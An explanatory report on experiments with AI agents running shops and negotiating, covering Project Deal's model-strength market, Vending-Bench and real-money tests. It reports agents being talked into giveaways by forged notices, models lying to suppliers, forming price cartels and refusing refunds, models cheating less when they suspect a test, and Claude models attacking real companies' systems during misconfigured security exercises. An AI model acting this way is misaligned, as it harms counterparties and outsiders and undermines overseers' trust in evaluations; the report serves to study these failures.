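A wallet's balance can drop without anyone exploiting the agent. When Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist, the failure was one of competence, because nobody had tricked it and nobody gained. If a customer had persuaded it to use the customer's own account, the shop's books would have looked the same, but the loss would have been theft. A thief could also steal the operator's password and empty the wallet without involving the model. To tell these cases apart, an operator has to check the logs for who started the transfer, what the agent had just read and who received the money.

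### Newer models

Newer models appear to resist crude tricks better, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation in phase two, and the agent's eagerness to please still made it easy for hostile testers to exploit. In the newsroom, the set-up with the CEO agent held out for a while, then also gave everything away. In Wang and colleagues' bargaining game, GPT-5.2 did best of the six models, but an attacker still took nearly all the available profit from it.

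Capability may also matter less than which company made the model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 simulated negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A model's developer was a better predictor of which side came out ahead than its capability.

More recent models can be hard bargainers themselves. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports on a simulated contest that Andon Labs ran in July 2026, in which several models operated vending machines side by side on a busy street. Each model paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, waited for the others to agree and then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day, Opus accused Sol of manipulation and matched its price. It later became the most ruthless trader of the group.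 An agent that remembers being cheated is harder to cheat again, so the profit from a trick's first use may overstate what it would earn over a year.

A fair comparison of two generations of models would need a new search for weaknesses in each. Replaying old attacks favours the newer model, whose developers may have trained it to resist them. The office and newsroom tests used different attackers, so they can't show how much the models improved.

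### Kindness, skill or lack of proof

Anthropic blames the models' training to be helpful and compares the agents to "a friend who just wants to be nice". *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) similarly describes an "agreeableness bias" that leads standard models to close as many deals as possible while giving up profit. This explanation fits the discounts well, since Claudius often had nothing to gain from them except a happier customer.

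Another possibility is that the models lack skill and would lose money even if they weren't trying to be nice. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it early and accurately, but it did not reliably get them better deals. They often responded to the other side's wishes without asking for something valuable in return, and the final deals depended largely on the opening offers.

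Training can make a model harder to exploit. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model trained on the results of its negotiations learned to open aggressively and held its own against hostile sellers. It is unclear whether such training makes a model less agreeable, more skilled or both.

Neither explanation fits the forged board notes very well. A kind and skilful human manager might also obey the board, but would probably phone one of its members first. Claudius received its orders, complaints and evidence as text, much of it through the same Slack channel, and had no dependable way to tell a real instruction from a fake one. In most of these cases, a fairly simple check would have helped:

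| Episode | What the agent accepted | A check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Appeals to fairness | A minimum price that software enforces |
| CEO election | One person's report of many votes | A count of the votes |
| Onion contract | A deal with no limit on losses | Human approval for bets on future prices |
| Free goods in the newsroom | A fake rule and forged board notes | Accepting such orders only from the operators' own accounts |

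Checks like these would reduce losses whichever explanation is right, but a shopkeeper has to take some claims on trust, such as a complaint that a drink was flat. An agent that demanded proof of everything would lose honest customers.

To help separate kindness from gullibility, researchers could send an agent two equally convincing forged notices, one ordering it to give everything away and the other ordering it to double its prices and refuse all refunds. An agent that mainly wants to please its customers should obey the first much more often. If an agent obeys both equally often, the problem is that it believes whatever it reads, and training it to be less generous would not protect it from other forgeries.

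## Bargaining between agents of unequal strength

In the office shop and in Freysa, people bargained with an agent. When both sides leave the bargaining to agents, the person with the stronger model may get the better price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a test of this in a week-long market for second-hand goods among the company's San Francisco staff in December 2025. Participants got a stronger or weaker model at random, so the results are much easier to attribute to the model than a shop's profit is.

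### Four copies of one market

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each got a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions. For example, one agent talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck" because an employee called Rowan had asked for that.

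The agents then traded on Slack, where software gave them turns in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They could not consult their owners and did not need anyone's approval for a sale. Afterwards the owners handed over the goods in person, and Anthropic paid out each person's budget as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants learned which one only after answering a survey about all four.

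In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They haggled in ordinary language, with no set procedure for offers. One owner told their agent to choose a present for itself, and it paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

### What the stronger model gained

The evidence on the two models comes mainly from the mixed markets. The intervals below are approximate and follow from Anthropic's published p-values:

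| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.8 to 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to 13.5 | 0.057 |
| Price as seller | +$2.68 | $0.30 to $5.10 | 0.030 |
| Price as buyer | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 | 0.015 |

The gain in the chance of a sale narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The other gains were significant, but the price effects could plausibly be anywhere from a few tens of cents to about $5.

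Opus was worth an average of $2.68 to a seller, or about 13% of the average price of $20.05, and about 12% of that price to a buyer. The average price is a fairer comparison than the median of $12 because a few expensive items can raise both the average gain and the average price.

Two extra deals per person is also a large difference. A blog post by dgallitelli summarising the project's technical appendix reports 364 deals in the two mixed markets. If half the agents ran on each model, Opus agents made about 6.2 deals each and Haiku agents about 4.4.

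Anthropic illustrates the price gap with a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs. The same owner's bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. In the $65 sale, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on the midpoint. The $27 difference is unusually large, at ten times the average effect.

A lab-grown ruby shows more clearly how such a gap can arise. Opus asked for $60, attracted several bidders and got $65. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Some of Opus's advantage came from a higher opening price and competition between buyers, not only from haggling.

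Average prices in the mixed markets, as dgallitelli reports them, also depended on who was buying:

| Seller | Buyer | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

In these figures, Opus sellers did better than Haiku sellers when the buyer was Haiku, but Opus buyers paid nearly the same to either model. The four groups contain different goods, though, and a few expensive ones could shift an average over 52 or 93 deals by several dollars. The estimates that compare the same item across markets are therefore more reliable.

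### A measure that needs no perfect play

To separate the models from the goods, Anthropic fitted an equation of this form to all 782 deals in the four markets:

price = item's usual price + market effect + a × (seller has Opus) + b × (buyer has Opus) + chance

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The first term accounts for price differences between items, such as a bicycle and a bag of ping-pong balls, and the second accounts for general differences between markets. With both accounted for, the estimates are a = $2.68 and b = −$2.45. Only the 161 items that sold at least twice contribute to these estimates, because an item that sold once has no second price to compare.

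This method compares what the same broken bicycle sold for with one model and with the other, so it doesn't require knowing the bicycle's true value or the highest price anyone could have got for it. The comparison of deals per person likewise sets each person's result with Opus against the same person's result with Haiku. A popular snowboard or a generous owner can't explain the gap between the models, because both were present in every market.

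An absolute score is possible when software plays the other side. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of running an online business, each supplier has a hidden lowest price, and the score is the share of the bargaining range the agent keeps. Accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50. Of 18 models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.596, so no model bargained its suppliers down to their limit. Project Deal can't be scored this way. Opus might have been an excellent negotiator or a poor one that was still better than Haiku, and no humans haggled over the same goods for comparison.

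Giving everyone Opus would not make everyone richer through better prices, because when Opus gets a seller $2.68 more, the buyer pays $2.68 more. It could still help if better agents found more worthwhile trades, but we can't tell from the deal totals. Of the 782 deals, 364 were in the two mixed markets and 186 in the market that counted, which leaves 232 for the second all-Opus market. The two all-Opus markets therefore differed by 46 deals despite having the same people, goods and model, while the mixed markets averaged 182.

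The price comparison's main weakness is that Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals. Agents chose which offers to pursue, and unsold items have no price. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities, which would exaggerate their advantage in haggling. A stricter comparison used only the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model. Opus got $3.64 more for these on average (p = 0.011), but this comparison still excludes items that either model failed to sell.

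### Unnoticed or unimportant

People whose agents ran on Haiku did not seem to mind. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. But an average on this scale can hide complaints, because opposite ratings cancel out. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, a Haiku user who felt cheated in both roles might rate one deal 2 as a buyer and another 6 as a seller, which averages to 4.

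A separate satisfaction question avoids this problem. Opus users rated their deals 0.22 points higher out of 7. The difference was not significant (p = 0.378), but the data are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.7 points.

The survey also asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This preference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had chosen Opus. Even if 70% of all people preferred Opus, a sample of 28 would reach 20 only about half the time. The survey therefore shows that the disadvantage was not obvious, but it is too small to show that people failed to notice it.

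They may also have noticed the difference but cared about something else. A Haiku user who made two sales and two purchases lost about $10 on price, but could easily have preferred that result because it included a book they wanted. Price also doesn't measure whether a purchase was sensible. For example, one participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

The disadvantage would be harder to spot outside an experiment. Anthropic's participants could compare four outcomes, but the owner of the bicycle would normally see only that it had sold for $38, and would have no reason to suspect that another model could have got $65.

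### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants wanted a pleasant agent, and others told theirs to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the aggressive instructions. According to dgallitelli, about 41% of participants had given them. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the advantage shrank to $0.95 and was not significant (p = 0.275). Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which was also not significant (p = 0.778).

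dgallitelli calls prompting a placebo in this setting, which goes too far. The buyers' p-value implies an interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers more than Opus did. People also chose their own instructions, and those who wanted a tough negotiator may have differed from their colleagues in what they owned and how much they cared about selling it. Chance gave the same person two different models, but it gave nobody two different sets of instructions. The comparison between models is therefore much better than the one between instructions. Anthropic itself notes that its result is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

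### Limits of a friendly market

Nobody honoured the deals from the two mixed markets, so no money changed hands in the bargains that best separate the models. This is less of a problem because owners gave their instructions before the trading began, knowing that one market would count but not which. Someone who named a careless minimum price risked having to sell a snowboard for that amount. The unhonoured deals do leave out what happens after a deal is agreed, such as a buyer seeing the bicycle's tyres and refusing to pay. Anthropic could have drawn the market that counted by lot from all four, but then some employees might have lost real money because of the model they were given.

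The participants had little reason to cheat one another. One told his agent that it was important to seem "nice and not a haggler", since the others were his co-workers. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive, and warns that agents dealing with companies could face attempts to extract secrets or plant hidden instructions. Project Deal measured who does better in friendly haggling, but it provides little evidence about how easily agents can be exploited, because nobody was trying to find the worst bargain an agent would accept.

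Both models also came from Anthropic, which designed the experiment and analysed the results. According to dgallitelli, the company did not publish its analysis plan in advance and has not released the data. The gap between Opus and Haiku may not be a good guide to the gap between models from different companies, which can differ in bargaining style as well as strength.

### Books, suppliers and other companies' models

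Anthropic followed up with a second market, *Project Swap*, in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like better. The goods were real, but a good result meant a better book rather than a better price.

Project Swap improved on the earlier test of instructions by assigning them. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that half of the 201 participants' agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also told to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus added about 0.12. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their owners would like less so that nobody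 went without.

This supports Project Deal's main finding, but the comparison of models again comes from trades that nobody carried out. Anthropic made the comparison by re-running the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions. It also found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners. Each participant had ranked ten books, and the agents put about 61% of the 45 possible pairs in the right order, or roughly 27 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. A longer interview might therefore help an owner more than a tougher agent would.

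Simulated bargaining gives mixed support for the claim that stronger models get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models from several companies in a setting where one side's gain was the other's loss. Stronger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, and larger versions of Qwen beat smaller ones. The choice of seller model mattered considerably more than the choice of buyer model, whereas the two effects were about equal in Project Deal.

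*When LLM Agents Negotiate* found an exception among three OpenAI models bargaining in a simulated supply chain. GPT-5.2 was the most capable, but as the buyer it left more of the gain to the seller. A capable model may aim for balance when its owner would prefer a one-sided deal. The market's structure could matter too. In Project Deal, an Opus agent could look for another seller or wait for a second bidder, and so benefit from its ability without driving a hard bargain.

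Colliander describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, in which warm agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones across more than 180,000 negotiations. This result is compatible with the small advantage ruthless agents had in Project Swap, because an agent can be friendly in every message and still concede nothing on price.

Vaccaro thinks good agents could give skilled representation to people who cannot afford a lawyer or broker, but could also increase inequality if only the well-off can pay for the best models. According to Colliander, Project Swap's researchers point to rules for human intermediaries as a possible remedy. An American stockbroker, for example, has to pass a licensing exam and seek the best available price for a client. The researchers suggest similar certification for agents, and a test of whether an agent has understood its client. A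 provider could also replay a sample of its customers' negotiations with a stronger model and tell them how much the price changed, as Anthropic did for its employees.

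## What makes the stakes real, and for whom

Each owner's wishes were the same in all four of Project Deal's markets, but the deals were honoured in only one. An agent selling the folding bicycle could not tell whether the sale would count, so real money could not have made it bargain harder. The owner did have something at stake, because they might have to hand over the bicycle.

An experiment can have real stakes in four senses. The operator can lose money. The agent's counterparties can gain or lose by dealing with it. Outsiders who never agreed to take part can be harmed. The model can treat the consequences of its actions as real, whether or not they are.

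### How money can affect a model

A shopkeeper who makes a profit can spend it, but a language model can't. Apart from chance, what it writes next depends on its training and on the text it receives. If the same model receives the same text twice, then

P(action | text, real money) = P(action | text, simulated money)

where P is the probability of a given action. Money can make a difference only by changing the training or the text.

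Training can make a model better at earning money and less honest about it. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6 at running Andon Labs' simulated vending machine. Anthropic had removed training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Andon Labs thinks the same training had also contributed to dishonest dealings.

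The text an agent reads includes the operator's instructions and whatever happens during the run. Andon Labs tells agents in its simulation that it will judge them only on their final bank balance, which gives them a reason to pursue simulated money. Using real money can also change what happens during a run. For example, some orders in Prediction Arena's real accounts went unfilled.

### Gift cards, prizes and pretend money

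In Project Deal, every dollar that one employee's agent spent went to another employee. The bargaining therefore had real stakes for the participants, but it didn't change the total of about $6,900 in gift cards that Anthropic owed.

In Freysa's first game, players' fees probably supplied most of the prize, and the developers risked at most around $10,000 of their own money. The players had more reason than the developers to care about the result, since one player could win the whole prize and the rest would lose their fees.

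An account that trades simulated funds at live prices has no counterparties. If its prompts match those of a real account, the model should trade the same way. The owner may still affect the results, because people who have deposited their own savings may write more careful instructions. DXRG's second fleet contained both kinds of account, but users chose whether to trade real money, so a difference between the two groups could come from differences between the users who made each choice.

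An operator could also run a real shop and tell the agent that its customers are simulated. The customers would still pay and the operator could still go broke, but the agent would have been told that no real money was at stake. Anthropic accidentally did something similar in the security tests described below.

| Case | Operator's money | Counterparties' stakes | Harm to outsiders | What the model is told |
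|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | About $1,000 | Real | Unlikely | It owns a vending machine |
| Project Deal's market that counted | A fixed total | Real | Unlikely | Its owner's wishes |
| Freysa's first game | Probably a small share of the prize | Real | Unlikely | Never to release the money |
| Live prices, simulated funds | None | None | None | Real prices |
| Vending-Bench 2 | None | None | None | It manages a machine in San Francisco |
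| Misconfigured security tests | No stake set | None intended | Serious | It is in a simulation |

### A year at a simulated vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent looks for wholesalers on the internet, orders from them by email and moves the goods from a storeroom to the machine. It pays a fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if it misses more than ten payments in a row. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Unsold stock has no value at the end, so a good agent should sell it off before the final day.

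Andon Labs based several of the simulation's difficulties on its experience with real vending machines. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. Dishonest suppliers make the simulation harsher in one respect than Anthropic's office shop, where Andon Labs' own staff played an honest wholesaler. The simulated company has the same name Claudius chose for the office business, Vendings and Stuff.

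Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives scores from September and describes how some of the models earned their money. Several of the models also played Vending-Bench Arena, where competing agents run machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance, alone | Conduct, alone or in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
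| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times; lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The model with the best score never lied, so dishonesty was not necessary for a high balance. A lie could still save money in a particular deal, though. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier to charge $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then falsely told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The new supplier matched that price, which saved the model 35 cents per can.

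Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if either the true figure was in the text the model could see or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This standard is sensible, but it probably misses some lies, since a model doesn't always write down why it chose a number.

Small differences in the scores mean little. The $1,947 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is smaller than the ±$2,094 margin the leaderboard gives for Opus 5 alone. The balances also leave out the cost of running the model, which was $104 per simulated year for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for Astra. Subtracting this cost reduces Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

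### Claude Opus 5 and the price cartel

Andon Labs published its account of Opus 5 in July 2026, when the model set a new record. Novak quotes Andon Labs' verdict that Opus 5 "lies, forms illegal cartels, threatens rivals, and refuses to pay refunds". Nobody could trick the model into paying scammers, a large improvement on the agents that ran the office shop.

Opus 5 set the record while running a vending machine alone, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes it to a year of competition. Opus 5 colluded in the Arena round but did not win it. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it finished second with around $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

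In this round, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and then undercut it by a cent. According to Сизов, the agents wrote to one another under human names, but each knew that its rivals were AI models. They could also report problems to the "management". Opus decided not to report Sol because it considered the trick competitive, not fraudulent. After Opus matched the lower price, Sol demanded that the management fine or disqualify Opus. The management replied to every complaint that it might or might not act, and it never intervened.

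These conditions make the result harder to apply to a real business. A company that fixed prices with its rivals could face an investigation, and suppliers it cheated could stop dealing with it. TechRepublic is right that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would do the same in a live business. But it does show that the model was able to organise a cartel, and did so when an operator rewarded only the balance and ignored complaints. Some real operators may create similar conditions by accident if they set a profit target and don't read the logs.

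The behaviour also changes between versions. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were deceptive, that Opus 4.8 improved and that Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier pattern. Opus 5 then formed cartels, which Opus 5.5 refused to do. All these models were supposed to maximise the same simulated balance, so the differences probably come more from training than from the size of the reward.

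### From $15,000 to a loss

The simulated balances look very different from the results of real businesses. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000 in the simulation, while all 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money. But the two tests differ in many ways:

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Make Me a Million-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Software generates sales | Strangers have to want a new product |
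| Advertising | A machine on a street attracts customers | All 12 sales came from adverts |
| Refunds | Several models refused them | The rules required easy refunds |
| Identity checks | The agent starts with a working business | Websites asked for birth dates and consent to their terms |
| Duration | One simulated year | 77 hours |
| OpenAI's model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |

The difference in duration alone explains most of the gap between the simulated and real results. Astra's simulated profit of about $15,015 averages $41 a day, or $132 over the 77 hours the real test lasted. In that test, its successor lost an average of $89 per business. On this rough comparison the gap is about $220, and it would be smaller if the simulated business also started slowly.

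Demand is probably the next most important difference. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a basic level of sales. Elasticity measures how strongly sales fall when the price rises. A common way to combine these numbers is

quantity sold = basic sales × (reference price / price)^e

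where e is the elasticity. If e is greater than 1 and each item costs the shop c, the most profitable price is c × e / (e − 1). For a drink that costs $1.50, with an elasticity of 2, that is $3.00. An agent that knows its customers follow a rule like this can work out a good price from a few weeks of sales. No such rule would have told Fable how many people wanted funeral programmes printed the same day.

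OpenAI's Astra models came ahead of Fable 5.2 by average profit in both the simulation and the real test. But Fable sold more than any other model in the real test despite coming 12th in the simulation, while the Astra models led the simulation and then sold nothing. Two models are too few to settle whether simulated scores predict real ones, and the comparison also involves two versions of Astra.

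Real vending machines would be a closer comparison, since the business is at least the same. The seven machines that Andon Labs described in August 2025 averaged about $2,000 each in sales, but they ran on older models and staff often helped them. In phase two, Anthropic also gave Claudius no way to pay for goods by itself, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. The operators were more cautious because the money was real, and this made the real test easier than the simulated one.

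### Agents that suspect a test

Fable 5.2's low rank in the simulation may partly reflect its suspicion that it was being tested. It treated a supplier's closure as a set-up, a customer's complaint as an exam question, and the businesses it dealt with as possible fakes. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it paid more than the wholesale price. Its suspicions were correct, but they didn't help it make money. 新智元 describes the suspicions and the timid trading together but doesn't report a test of the same model without the suspicions, so it is less certain that they caused the timid trading.

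Suspecting a simulation can affect an agent's profit and also make it more or less honest. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs observes that a model can excuse misconduct by reasoning that it affects no real people. But Opus 4.8 sometimes avoided misconduct because it wondered how the simulation might punish it. It turned down a price-fixing deal as "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused similar deals on ethical grounds. Both refusals look the same in the results, but an agent that refuses only out of fear of punishment might agree to a real deal if it thought nobody would find out.

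In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. This statement cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it fits the model's other results. Across the author's set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its grading. Its lower rate on the tempting tasks may reflect skill at recognising deliberate traps more than honesty.

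It is also unclear what the added sentence changed. The agent was told that someone was measuring its behaviour, but not that the consequences were imaginary. An agent might behave better if it thinks it is being watched, and worse if it thinks its customers aren't real. Researchers could separate these effects by telling some agents that their customers are real and others that their customers are simulated, and telling half of each group that someone will review their conduct.

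According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model's belief that it was being tested had influenced a specific choice. It found such signs in 43% of the behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

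That omission matters because the 43% can't be turned into a correction without it. If a is the share of runs in which the model acts on the suspicion of a test, then

observed misconduct = a × (rate in those runs) + (1 − a) × (rate in the others)

Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 5% of runs, and the model suspects a test in 43% of them. The misconduct rate in the remaining runs could be anywhere from zero, if the model misbehaves only when it suspects a test, to 8.8% (5% / 0.57), if it never misbehaves when it suspects one. This range assumes that both groups of runs offered the same temptations and that the tools detected every case in which the model suspected a test.

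In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic accepts that Claude may notice a test but asks it to act as if the consequences may be real. If a model did this reliably, it would matter much less whether an experiment used real money.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

The opposite error is more dangerous. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises had a fictional target, and the instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

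In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently run by security companies that scan new software. The model then entered one company's live database. The repository removed the software within an hour.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

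Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the exercise. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of cases. It could recognise the real internet, but after hours of work on the exercise it explained the evidence away.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the record with edited evidence. Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from carrying out the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing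 in 22% of replays.

Evidence of real harm therefore changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. The replays also have limits, since they started partway through a run in which the model was already pursuing the plan. A reminder to stay within the exercise made the model stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

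Believing that a target is real isn't enough to make an agent careful either. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company shared the fictional target's name. It downloaded user data and deleted records. In replays where Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model did stop as soon as it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most replays, so its stopping may have been luck.

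In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% means for real systems, and researchers can't safely find out by letting the models attack real companies.

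The incidents involved models that had instructions to practise cyberattacks, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A shop's agent could still make the same mistake on a smaller scale. For example, an agent that has read about Vending-Bench and finds itself running a vending machine for a company called Vendings and Stuff has good reason to suspect that it is in a simulation, even if the customers are real.

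### What real money adds

The best argument for using real money is that it attracts people who want something. Employees wanted cheap tungsten, journalists wanted a story and Freysa's players wanted the prize, and they thought of things that a programmer might not have put into a simulation. Anthropic gave much the same reason for running its shop. A model also can't learn the rules for sales in a real market from a published paper.

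But most of this value comes from the counterparties, not from the operator's possible loss. The journalists could have forged the same board notes even if the snacks had been donated. Fewer people would have bothered if there had been no goods or prize. The test needs stakes for the people who deal with the agent, while the operator's stake mainly determines how soon somebody steps in.

Real businesses are also expensive to repeat. Five simulated years with GPT-6 Sol cost about $520 in model fees and produce five results under the same conditions. Andon Market produced one result in four months, during which its balance fell by $38,000, and nobody can rerun those months with a different model. The simulation is clearly better for comparing two models, provided that they don't respond very differently when they suspect a test.

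The two approaches can be combined. Andon Labs could hire people to play the suppliers in Vending-Bench and let them keep 10% of whatever they overcharge. If an agent overpaid by $2,000 over the year, the suppliers would earn $200. Five such runs with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $1,500 in bonuses and model fees, plus wages. The suppliers would have a financial reason to look for the agent's weaknesses, and Andon Labs could still give every model the same starting conditions. The agent might still suspect a test, but its suppliers would be real people.

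## Whether small stakes can stand in for large ones

An operator who gives an agent $1,000 usually wants to know whether to trust it with more. Suppose the agent loses 2% of its account in a month. The simplest forecast for a $1 million account is a monthly loss of $20,000, which is also 2%. This forecast depends on four premises:

1. The agent decides in the same way when more is at risk.
2. Its counterparties try equally hard to take advantage of it.
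3. It has the same options and the same amount of time to use them.
4. Its losses grow in proportion to the stake.

If any of these is false, the true loss could be much higher or lower than 2%. Most of the direct evidence is about how decisions change with the size of the stake, and much of it comes from experiments on people.

### How people decide when more is at risk

Economists have long debated whether people behave differently in experiments when they can earn more. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied the pay. Most commonly, higher pay didn't change average performance, though it usually reduced the spread of results. It often improved performance on judgement tasks where extra effort makes a difference.

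Attitudes to risk depend more on the amount at stake. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people, mostly students, ten choices between a safe and a risky lottery. The safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky lottery paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. Someone who cared only about average winnings would pick the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one.

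Holt and Laury then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. Some of these larger payoffs were hypothetical and some were real. The table gives the average number of safe choices:

| Larger payoffs | Small real payoffs, first time | Large hypothetical payoffs | Large real payoffs | Small real payoffs, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 times | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
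| 90 times | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

Only large real payoffs made people much more cautious. At 90 times the original amounts, the risky lottery paid $346.50 or $9, and six of the 18 people who faced it chose the safe lottery until the higher prize was certain. Their caution largely disappeared when the payoffs became small again, which suggests that the money caused it rather than practice. A trial with small real payoffs or a questionnaire would have led researchers to expect about five safe choices at the largest payoffs, about two fewer than people made.

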